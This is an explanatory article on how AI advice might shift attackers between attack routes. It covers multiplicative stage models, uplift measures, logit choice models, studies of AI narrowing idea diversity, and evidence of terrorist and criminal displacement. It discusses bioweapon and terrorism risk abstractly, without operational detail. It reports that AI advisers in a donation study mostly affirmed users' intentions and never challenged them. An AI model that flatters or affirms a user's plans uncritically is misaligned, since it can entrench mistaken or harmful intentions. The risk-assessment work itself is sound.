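# Pathway substitution: when AI advice changes the route an attacker takes

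## Attack routes, stages and the meaning of uplift

Someone planning an attack has to choose a method and a way to obtain what it requires. AI advice at this point may help them carry out the plan they already had, or it may move them to another plan with different obstacles. The second effect, called pathway substitution, can change how dangerous the person is. It matters for risk assessment because assessors usually start from one plan and estimate how much AI helps with each part of it.

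Those estimates matter because the main AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require stricter safeguards for a model that crosses one. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that new laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, increasingly require such frameworks. They argue that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm, the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the harm if it does.

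### Routes, stages and bottlenecks

A route is one complete way to carry out an attack: an agent or method, a way of obtaining it and a way of using it. Analysts divide a route into stages, the steps an attacker has to get through, and choose how finely to divide it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) uses five stages for biological threats: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, describes ideation as actively planning an attack and places it before any design or laboratory work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the same five stages.

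Other ways of dividing an attack into stages are just as defensible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists eight steps for chemical and biological attacks (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In three of the eight, the attacker chooses the domain, the agent and the target before obtaining anything.

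Whatever the division, the chance of getting from one end of the route to the other is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, p₂ the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. Because every p after the first is conditional, the formula is the chain rule of probability and holds whether or not the stages are independent. It can give the wrong answer when the probabilities put into it are not conditional. Suppose half of a group have the skill to pass both of two stages and the other half can pass neither. A researcher who tests the whole group on each stage separately gets 50% both times and multiplies to get 25%, although half the group would pass both stages. Anterola and colleagues list ignoring correlation between stages as one of the simplifications in their model.

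Route A is an invented example of how the product behaves. The last column is the chance of passing with AI divided by the chance without it.

| Stage of route A | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| Acquisition | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Production | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Release | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Whole route | 0.012 | 0.030 | 2.5 |

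Without AI, about one attempt in eighty succeeds. The bottleneck, the stage where attempts are most likely to fail, is acquisition, which stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. Help at this stage can therefore raise the success rate the most. An assistant that made planning perfect would raise it only from 1.2% to 1.5%, while one that removed the acquisition problem altogether would raise it to 12%. In general, help at a single stage can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of passing that stage without help.

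This arithmetic underlies a common reason for doubting that chatbots add much to biological risk. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, observe that access to information is typically only an early stage, and that no harm follows until someone has made a dangerous substance and dispersed it. OpenAI came to a similar view after its study found that information was easier to find online than its researchers had expected, which made laboratory access and expertise more likely to be the bottleneck. If people already pass the early stage fairly often, help with it cannot raise the product much. The argument is sound for a given route, but on a hypothetical route B the hard stage could be a different one, or no stage might be as hard as acquisition is on route A.

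The idea of a single bottleneck is a simplification. The experts Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* mostly rejected the idea that one hard step blocks every attempt. Many preferred to think of several imperfect layers of defence, where removing two layers can do much more than removing either one. The formula has the same property because ratios at different stages multiply. In the table, two gains of 1.5 and one of 1.125 combine to about 2.5.

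### Uplift

Uplift is the gain in performance or success that an AI system gives a person compared with the same person working without it. It differs from capability because a model may give an excellent answer but provide no uplift if the person would have found the answer anyway. Gupta and colleagues measure the gain against what a non-expert can do with public tools alone. Peppin and colleagues note that many writers call the same idea marginal risk.

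Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the term for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The guidelines also distinguish uplift, which implies improvement, from a treatment effect, which can be negative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats uplift as too vague to measure until an explicit risk model defines it.

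Uplift in the probability of success can be measured as a difference, p′ − p, or as a ratio, p′/p, where p is the probability without AI and p′ is the probability with it. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. In one of Righetti's hypothetical scenarios, the share of people able to do the laboratory work rises from about 1% to 11% among those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and from about 20% to 40% among laboratory biologists with doctorates. The biologists gain more by difference (20 percentage points against 10), but the bachelor's degree holders gain more by ratio (elevenfold against twofold).

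A ratio at one stage carries over unchanged to the whole route, but a difference shrinks because the other stages must also succeed. A 1.5-fold gain at acquisition on route A is therefore a 1.5-fold gain overall, while the same gain expressed as a difference is five percentage points at that stage but only 0.6 of a point over the whole route. Readers can therefore learn little about risk from a study that reports "a five-point uplift" until they know the rest of the route.

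Some models include more than the chance of success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes that chance depend on how much time an actor puts into an attempt, and treats uplift as the difference in annual risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack works), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better defended victims).

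### From one stage to an end-to-end estimate

OpenAI's 2024 study measured uplift separately at each stage. Its researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. Every participant did five written tasks, one for each stage, in random order. Graders who did not know which answers had AI help scored them from 1 to 10 on accuracy and other measures. The uplift at a stage was the difference in mean score between participants with GPT-4 and those without. The differences in accuracy were small and not statistically significant.

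Such a result can't be used directly as a p in the formula, because a score of 6 out of 10 is not a 60% chance of success. OpenAI's researchers also counted how many participants reached 8 out of 10, which gives a share of people, but only of those who can write a good answer. OpenAI warned that the study did not test whether anyone could physically build what they described. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* studies laboratory work instead, and recommends several well-defined measures of success at key points along a protocol rather than one overall verdict.

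OpenAI's researchers also tied each of the five tasks to a different biological agent and process, a sensible precaution against teaching anyone a complete recipe. The five scores therefore do not belong to any one route, and multiplying them would not give the success rate of any possible attack. Gupta and colleagues instead had each participant plan one attack, with the domain, agent and target given in advance. Expert graders scored each step and also directly estimated how likely the whole plan was to lead to delivery of a weapon.

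Analysts who multiply stage estimates usually fix the scenario and its stages first. They then estimate each stage without AI, from historical records, expert opinion or the control group of a trial, and raise those estimates wherever they expect AI to help. Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Specialists, and language models prompted to act as specialists, estimated how much each step would improve if an AI system could solve test problems of a given difficulty, and a simulation combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

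The last step accounts for the number of people who try. If fifty people a year attempted route A, the figures in the table would imply 0.6 successes a year without AI and about 1.5 with it. Multiplying by the harm per success gives the expected harm per year. This calculation assumes that none of the fifty switches to another route.

### One threat model among many

A threat model describes who might do harm and by what means. Righetti sets out biological threat models in four columns: the actor, the biological agent, the method of acquisition and the route to harm. Each threat model combines one entry from each column. "Route to harm" is narrower than "route" in the sense above, since it distinguishes deliberate use from accidents and from threats.

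The table has five kinds of actor, five of agent, four methods of acquisition and four routes to harm, which makes 400 combinations. Many are implausible and others hardly differ from one another, but the number gives an idea of how little of the field one estimate covers. Righetti deliberately takes a single scenario, in which individuals or groups of up to five people try to cause an epidemic, and says that other threat models need separate analysis. Murray and colleagues describe cyberattacks by actor, target and vector (the sequence of events that leads to the harm). They cut the possible combinations to nine, preferring scenarios that were common in the past and leaving out any where they expect AI to make a negligible difference.

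In the four columns, a person changes route when the entry under actor stays the same and at least one of the other three changes.

### Easing and switching

Suppose a novice wants a boat by the end of the summer and plans to build one from planks. The novice has a 90% chance of choosing suitable plans, a 10% chance of making watertight joints, and an 80% chance of finishing the job after that, so the overall chance of success is about 7%. Joinery is the bottleneck. If lessons from an adviser raise the chance of watertight joints to 30%, the overall chance rises to about 22%. Making a stage less difficult while the route stays the same is called easing.

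The adviser could instead suggest a kit with panels that slot together. The stages are then ordering the kit (90%), assembling it (70%) and finishing (80%), and the chance of a boat is about 50%. The novice is still as bad at joinery, but the kit doesn't require any. This is switching, or pathway substitution. Easing raises one of the p's in the formula, while switching replaces them all with the p's for a different route.

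A trial that tested novices on joinery, with and without the adviser, would detect only the first kind of help, while a trial that counted boats in the water in September would detect both. The kit boat may also be smaller than the one the novice had in mind. Similarly, an attack route with a better chance of success may do less harm when it succeeds, so switching routes can raise the probability of success without raising expected harm.

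Whether a change counts as easing or switching depends partly on how the analyst has drawn the route. Murray and colleagues allow for forks inside a stage. In an OR, the attacker may try every technique and needs only one to work, while in a CHOICE the attacker can try only one. Suppose a stage has two techniques with chances of 30% and 50%, which succeed or fail independently. Under OR, the stage succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). Under CHOICE, it succeeds 30% or 50% of the time, depending on which technique the attacker picks. Advice to pick the second technique can therefore raise the chance from 30% to 50% without teaching the attacker anything about either one. An analyst who treats the stage as a single step will record this as easing, while one who draws the techniques as separate routes will record a switch.

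## How advice at the planning stage changes the choice of route

In the CHOICE example, the attacker could try only one technique, and advice helped by identifying the better one. Advice can help in the same way when the choice is between whole routes. Predicting when advice will change an attacker's route, and when that change will matter, requires a model of how people choose.

### How an actor picks a route

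An actor can choose only from their known-route set, the routes they are aware of and would consider, however well another route would work. Shoppers similarly compare only a limited "consideration set" of products because searching takes time (Allu and Kagan, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, 2026).

For each route in the set, the actor has beliefs about how likely it is to work, how much its effect would be worth to them, and what it would cost in money, time and risk of arrest. A simple way to combine these beliefs is:

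V_r = q̂_r × b_r − c_r

Here q̂_r is the actor's estimate of route r's chance of success, b_r is the value the actor puts on its effect, and c_r is its perceived cost. The actor picks the route with the highest V. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, similarly describe an attacker who maximises expected utility using his own preferences and probabilities. The actor's choice depends on q̂_r, but the outcome depends on the real chance of success, q_r, so someone who overrates a route may choose it and fail.

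People with the same information still make different choices. Analysts often allow for this with a logit rule, which gives the share π_r of actors who choose route r:

π_r = exp(V_r / s) / Σ_k exp(V_k / s)

Each route gets a weight that grows with how good it looks, and its share is its weight divided by the total weight of all the known routes. s sets the amount of noise. If s is close to zero, almost everyone takes the best-looking route, and if s is very large, the shares are nearly equal. When route A looks better than route B by s, 73% of actors choose A. When the gap is three times s, 95% do.

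The noise may come from the actors, who can be inconsistent, or from the analyst, who cannot see what they believe. Rios and Rios Insua take the second view. They assume that the attacker always picks what looks best to him, and they derive the probability of each choice from the defender's uncertainty about his beliefs. They object to Paté-Cornell and Guikema's older rule, which makes the probability of each attack proportional to its perceived expected utility, because a true maximiser would not spread his choices in that way. The logit rule partly avoids this objection, since it approaches strict maximising as s shrinks. But under this rule, a new route draws the same proportion of actors away from every old one, even if it closely resembles only one of them.

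### The route-share formula

If π_r is the share of actors who choose route r and q_r is the success rate of those who do, the overall chance of success is:

P = Σ π_r q_r

The sum runs over every route and should also include the option of not attacking, with a success rate of zero, so that the shares add up to 1. Otherwise P could rise simply because the least capable people had given up and dropped out of the average.

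Suppose an AI system becomes available. The change in P splits exactly into two terms:

Easing = Σ π_r(before) × [q_r(after) − q_r(before)]

Switching = Σ [π_r(after) − π_r(before)] × q_r(after)

The easing term measures how much better people do if everyone stays on their original route. The switching term measures the effect of people moving between routes, using the success rates that apply once AI is available. It is positive when people move to routes with better chances and negative when they move to worse ones. A fixed-chain model has a single route whose share is 1 before and after, so its switching term is always zero.

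The two terms add up to the whole change, but the division between them is partly a convention. If AI makes a route easier and also attracts people to it, the newcomers benefit from both changes, and this version of the split counts their whole gain as switching. Using the old success rates in the switching term and the new shares in the easing term would give the same total, but would count as easing the part of their gain that comes from the route becoming easier. When both effects are large, two analysts could therefore report quite different amounts of switching from identical data.

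Data for the switching term are also harder to find. A route that nobody took before has a previous share of zero, so it contributes nothing to easing, and its entire contribution depends on an absolute success rate that has never been recorded. Murray and colleagues had a similar problem in their cyber models. They point out that choosing realistic absolute values for attacks that a low-skilled actor could not previously attempt is a different task from estimating how much AI improves an existing type of attack. They also discuss help with strategy and planning, such as recommending the next step, as a separate issue from the success rates of individual steps.

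Multiplying each term of the sum by h_r, the harm if route r succeeds, gives the expected harm, H = Σ π_r q_r h_r.

### Four ways advice can act

Advice can introduce routes the actor had not considered, correct the actor's beliefs, identify a route that suits the actor's skills and resources, or change what the actor wants.

An adviser who knows only what a person hopes to achieve can suggest a route the person hadn't considered, and the person will switch if it looks better than their current favourite. But people tend to ask about what they already have in mind, so they may not hear of new routes. Allu and Kagan asked residents of New York and New Jersey to search several thousand live events, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they chose. Participants used ordinary filters, a chat interface, or both. Chat users saw no menu of event types, so they asked for what they assumed was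 available and got results of that kind. They often chose one of the first suggestions. People who were browsing valued their final choice less with chat than with the other interfaces, while people looking for a particular artist or team did just as well with chat. However, the chat tool could only retrieve listings, and a general assistant might suggest an alternative the user had not asked about.

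Correcting beliefs leaves the set unchanged but changes q̂_r, c_r or the effect the actor expects. The adviser has to know or guess what the actor currently believes. Correcting a mistake raises P only if the mistake was leading the actor to a worse route, and sometimes it lowers P. For instance, an actor may choose an unreliable route after learning that it costs much less than they had thought.

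An adviser may also leave the mistake uncorrected. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The researchers classed 87% of the AI advisers as affirming the person's intention, against 47% of the human ones, and found no AI adviser that challenged it outright. Participants still found the AI more trustworthy and its advice more convincing. Such a conversation could make an actor with a mistaken belief surer of it.

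Because q_r is an average over people, a route that suits most actors may not suit one who has unusual training or very little money. In matching, an adviser that knows the person's skills, budget, time and helpers can replace the average with an estimate for that person. The estimate depends on what the person discloses. Beginners often cannot judge their own abilities, and an attacker has reasons to leave things out.

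The route-share formula can also misclassify gains that come from matching people to routes that suit their skills. Suppose two people want to build boats. One is good with wood but has bought a kit, and the other is good at following instructions but is working from planks. An adviser persuades them to trade methods, and both become more likely to finish. Each method still has one user, so the route shares have not changed and the switching term is zero. The improvement therefore appears in the easing term, although neither person has become more skilled. An analyst can avoid this by grouping actors with similar skills, applying the formula to each group, and combining the results.

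Advice that changes the aim alters b_r, the value the actor puts on each effect. It could move someone towards a more destructive goal, a less destructive one, or none. To change the aim, the adviser has to engage with the person's reasons, and the charity experiment suggests that a short conversation may achieve little. People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. What people said they would give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave.

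The AI's recommendations moved a long way towards the views of the people it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A four-minute chat about a donation is weak evidence about someone planning violence, and advice does sometimes change conduct. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI had written it.

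### Does AI advice narrow or widen the options people consider?

Researchers have studied this question mostly with harmless creative tasks. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Readers then rated the stories for novelty and usefulness without knowing which had AI help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%, and the writers who had scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained most.

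The stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range seen among unaided writers when writers had access to one AI idea, and by 8.9% when they had access to five. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the AI ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that the ideas had partly anchored the writers.

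Later work found the same narrowing in other tasks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments on people working with and without AI. People with AI did 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity figure is large but comes from only six effect sizes in four studies. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI at work, describes an extreme case in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas.

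One reason is that a language model tends to give similar answers to different people. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) note in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that ideas from independent sessions with a model are usually less diverse than ideas from independent groups of people. Using a different model may not add much variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) compared solutions across models and found that they remained similar, even when the prompts asked for novelty and made individual ideas more unusual.

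Narrowing can also happen when people know every option. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists that showed all 150 options. According to the paper, using AI agents made people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. In terms of the choice model, the known-route set was complete, so any narrowing must have come from how people, or the agents acting for them, chose within it.

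How far AI advice narrows the choice of method also depends on the type of task. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had 20 programmers do some tasks alone and others with an AI assistant. Raters judged 32 of the 40 AI-assisted solutions correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unaided ones. For problems with strict limits on time or memory, the average distance between solutions was 44.9% lower with AI, even with incorrect solutions excluded. For open-ended design problems there was no reliable difference. The narrowing result is based on very few programs, but the study is a useful harmless parallel to route choice because programmers also have to pick one of several methods that could work.

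The study also shows that bunching doesn't have to reduce the number of ideas in circulation. Saghi and colleagues counted 18 distinct ideas with AI and 18 without, but they think that on the constrained problems the people with AI clustered more tightly around a few of them. If attackers behaved the same way, the list of routes in use might look unchanged while the route shares shifted a great deal.

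Other experiments did not find this narrowing. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 people example ideas from ChatGPT and from earlier participants, then asked them for an idea of their own. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more diverse but did not change how creative each idea was. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and the resulting stories were as diverse as those of unaided writers. The narrowing may therefore come from giving everyone the same assistant in the same configuration.

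Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, help to explain the disagreement because they varied how people and AI systems divided the work of writing short stories and proposing scientific hypotheses. Diversity fell most when users copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers themselves, diversity was slightly below the human-only level for stories and above it for hypotheses. Drawing on five models and many personas reduced the loss in most settings. AI suggestions therefore seem to narrow a group's choices most when people adopt them unchanged, and may widen those choices when people use the suggestions as a starting point.

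### What funnelling would mean for predictability

If advice funnels many attackers to the same idea, they become easier to predict. An analyst can measure this with C, the chance that two actors picked at random take the same route:

C = Σ π_r²

If everyone takes one route, C is 1, and if actors divide evenly among ten routes, C is 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues use a broader version of the same measure, which allows for partial similarity between two answers. Their derivation shows how it depends on the fraction x of people who use the AI. Translated to routes, it becomes:

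C(x) = (1 − x)² C_U + x² C_A + 2x(1 − x) C_UA

In an invented example, two unaided actors have a 20% chance of choosing the same route (C_U), two advised actors have a 60% chance (C_A), and one of each has a 10% chance (C_UA). If a fifth of actors use AI, the chance that any two choose the same route falls from 20% to about 18%, because the advised actors take routes that the others rarely take. It rises to 25% when half use AI and to 60% when all do. A few advised actors can therefore make attacks slightly less predictable before wider use makes them much more so. Several of the curves that Nguyen and colleagues measured had a similar shape, with diversity highest at partial adoption, although they simulated adoption by mixing answers from separate groups.

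A defender who expected strong funnelling could put typical questions to the leading models many times, see which routes came up most often, and concentrate protection there. The similarity between models in *IDEAFix* suggests that it might not matter much which ones the attackers used. But the forecast would be poor for actors who received advice closely matched to their different skills and means. It would also miss routes that people thought of themselves and that models rarely suggest. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) identifies regions of idea space that AI covers sparsely. These gaps persisted across 66 models, and collaboration between people and AI did not close them. The human ideas that fell in them were not simply bad ideas.

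Predictability alone also doesn't determine P. Attacks become both more predictable and more dangerous if everyone converges on a route with a high success rate, but P falls if they converge on a poor one. How much defenders benefit depends on whether they can protect the favoured route before many people have used it, and on where attackers go next. The experiments on stories, toys and programs can't settle either point.

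### How large is the effect likely to be?

There are good reasons to think that switching adds little to the danger. One is that anyone can already look up alternatives on the web. Peppin and colleagues describe a RAND trial in which 45 people planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The plans made with a language model did not score significantly higher. An earlier study had concluded that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no internet-only group for comparison. Similarly, Allu and Kagan found that adding AI to ordinary search filters improved neither people's choices nor the time they took.

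This is a strong argument against a large effect from adding routes, since a good public list may work as well as a chatbot. It is a weaker argument against an effect from matching, because a web reader has to work out alone which of many general accounts fits their circumstances. The trial scores also don't show whether advice made people switch routes, since two groups can choose different routes and still write plans of equal average quality. The trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can add.

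Another objection is that every route may require the same hands-on skill. For biological attacks, Peppin and colleagues mention estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. Suppose all routes share a stage that actors pass with probability g, and m_r is the chance of passing everything else on route r. Then q_r = g × m_r, and the total is:

P = g × Σ π_r m_r

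P cannot exceed g whatever route people choose, so if g is 2%, switching cannot raise the success rate above 2%. Switching can still multiply a very small risk, because g cancels out of the ratio of P after the switch to P before it. The objection therefore weakens claims about the size of the danger more than claims about the relative effect of advice. How much it weakens them depends on whether all routes really require the skill, which a study of one route cannot show.

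Confident but mistaken advice may also lead the actor to leave a workable route for one that fails, which makes the switching term negative and reduces the risk. If an assistant refuses to discuss any of the routes, the shares do not change. If it discusses only some of them, the actor learns more about those routes, and they may start to look better. A developer who measures only how often a model refuses on one route would not see this.

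Some actors are attached to a method because it has a meaning for them or their group. In the choice model, they value one route's effect far more than the others'. Under the logit rule, if an alternative trails the favourite by 5s, advice that narrows the gap by s raises the alternative's share from about 0.7% to 1.8%. Ordinary users also seem to consult AI rather late in their decisions. *Beyond Tools* (2025), an interview study of heavy users, found that people often presented their own analysis of the options and wanted reassurance. Advice at that stage will mostly confirm a choice.

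AI advice more easily sways people who have no firm plan. Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas had little effect on the most inventive writers and a large effect on the least inventive, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found signs that people knowingly adopt AI ideas when a task is difficult. If attackers respond the same way, most of those who switch routes would be undecided beginners. The average effect across all actors could then be small even if the effect on this group were large. Beginners also start with the lowest success rates, so whether their switching matters depends on how much hands-on skill the new route still requires.

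Advice can also lead people to a less harmful route or persuade them to give up. Both count as switching and can lower expected harm. An honest account of the difficulties might make people give up without trying to persuade them, because it lowers q̂_r and raises c_r on every route until not attacking looks best. But an adviser that mostly affirms what people already intend, as the AI did in the charity experiment, will rarely discourage anyone. An assistant may behave quite differently when someone reveals a violent plan, and a donation study cannot measure how often that person would then stop.

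## Evidence that attackers switch methods

The people in the experiments on donations, stories and computer programs had no dangerous aims. Researchers studying how people who plan violence choose between methods have mostly looked at what happened after a government made one kind of attack harder. If attackers have other routes in mind and care mainly about the result, other kinds of attack should then become more common. Most of this evidence predates AI chatbots and concerns attackers who met an obstacle, not attackers who received advice. It is still relevant to the route-share formula because it shows whether π changes when one route gets worse.

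### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler suspected that some would-be hijackers had switched to other types of attack. In the University of Alabama news article *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms that economise on scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to take more resources, he expects them to move to similar types.

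Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this idea on quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 about transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country. They combined two techniques. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters, so it can pick up a link between hijackings in spring and kidnappings in summer. Intervention analysis adds a variable that is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards. A simplified equation for kidnappings would be:

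K_t = a + b × K_(t−1) + c × J_(t−1) + d × M_t + e_t

Here K_t is the number of kidnappings in quarter t, J_(t−1) is the number of hijackings in the previous quarter, M_t is the metal-detector variable, and e_t is the error term. The immediate effect of metal detectors is d. If b is between 0 and 1, part of any rise carries over into the next quarter, so the long-run effect is larger. If c is zero, the long-run effect is d / (1 − b). For example, if d were 2 and b were 0.5, metal detectors would add two kidnappings in the first quarter and four a quarter in the long run.

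Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but that kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, increased. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. Sandler, Enders and Cauley had already found in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990) that metal detectors reduced hijackings and increased other hostage-taking, while international agreements made no discernible difference.

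The embassy result shows why counting attacks isn't enough. In an article from the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concludes that attackers who targeted people instead of buildings may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. In terms of expected harm, attackers had moved towards a route with a higher h.

### How far to trust the result

These are counts of events, and they do not follow particular groups over time. Hijackers may have become kidnappers, or they may have given up while unrelated groups took up kidnapping for their own reasons. The statistical model can rule out some coincidences because it accounts for earlier trends in each type of attack, but it can't rule out the effect of another change at about the same time as the metal detectors. The University of Alabama article describes a one-for-one substitution into kidnappings and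 hostage-taking, while the 1993 paper's abstract describes only an increase in these attacks.

Few independent studies exist to check whether attackers switch methods. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley looked for rigorous evaluations of any measure against terrorism and found only seven among more than 20,000 publications. Five of these dealt with airport screening, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives their pooled effect on hijackings as −6.25, a clear reduction.

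The five studies contained 28 separate findings about airport screening. All twelve findings that showed a decrease in attacks measured hijackings, and all thirteen that showed an increase measured other kinds of attack. This pattern supports switching, but less strongly than it first appears, because Enders, Sandler or their co-author Jon Cauley worked on four of the five studies, and those four cover overlapping years and the same policy change. They are closer to one result analysed several ways than to four separate confirmations.

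Later research tested whether attackers shifted to American targets abroad after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States greatly increased security at home. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used the same kind of model on data from 1994 to 2013 and found that attacks fell both at home and abroad. They attribute this to what the groups were able and willing to do, since most foreign groups hostile to the United States are fighting local conflicts and rarely attempt distant operations. Tighter American security therefore did little to disrupt their usual activity, and they had no lost attacks to make up for elsewhere.

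This is good evidence against automatic displacement, but it concerns only place. A group could keep the number and location of its attacks unchanged and still adopt a different method. In a later study, *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020) found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, reduces the rise from 41 percentage points to 18. With a 64% share, the number of attacks would have to fall by nearly two thirds before the number of deadly attacks fell below its earlier level. More lethal methods could explain the rise, but so could less determined attackers giving up, if their attacks were the least deadly.

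Attackers sometimes adapt by switching to simpler methods. In a study of the barrier that Israel built in the West Bank, Perry, a criminologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his co-authors found that attackers in some places turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning. This is clearer evidence of a change in method than the post-2001 studies provide. They also found that attacks and deaths declined on the Palestinian side of the barrier, by considerably more than earlier research on crime prevention would have suggested.

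### How often ordinary crime moves

Criminologists have studied the same question for much longer, usually under the name displacement. A burglar who meets a new lock may try another street, another time of day, another way in or another kind of crime. The last two are the closest to pathway substitution. Protecting one place can also have the opposite effect and reduce crime in nearby places that received no protection, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

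Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement (crime shifting to another place, time, target or method) or diffusion (crime also falling beyond what the measure targeted). Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. Where crime did move, less of it moved on average than the measure had prevented.

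According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each check gave evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and readers should treat the totals only as a general guide. The 26% is therefore the share of checks where crime seemed to move, not the share of offenders who moved, and a study with many checks counts for more than a study with one. About half of the more than 200 available evaluations did not examine displacement or diffusion at all. Evaluators also find it easier to count burglaries in the next street than to notice that a burglar has taken up fraud, so they probably miss changes of method more often than any other kind of displacement.

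Even so, a lot of crime seems to stop instead of moving, for plausible reasons. The European Crime Prevention Network's briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) explains that much crime depends on an easy opportunity in a particular place, such as an industrial area that is deserted at night. Many offenders who lose that opportunity are likely to give up instead of looking for another. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd explain that protection spreads because offenders don't know how far the new risk extends and overestimate how much the measure has reduced the rewards of the crime.

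The logit rule from the choice model helps explain why displacement is usually partial. Suppose that 60% of a group of thieves would choose route A, 10% would choose route B, and 30% would not steal. If route A disappears, the other options keep their relative weights, so route B's share rises to 25% and the share who do not steal rises to 75%. Of the 60 in every 100 who lost their route, 15 switched and 45 gave up. Now suppose a more committed group in which 60% would choose A, 35% would choose B, and only 5% would not steal. Under the same rule, 87.5% choose B once route A is gone, so seven in eight of those who lost their route switched.

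How much of the criminology applies to terrorism therefore depends on how attractive attackers find doing nothing. Someone who has spent months planning a political attack is probably less willing to give up than an opportunistic thief. But Hsu and colleagues' findings suggest that ideological groups can also give up, in this case because the alternatives were out of reach or outside the groups' main concerns.

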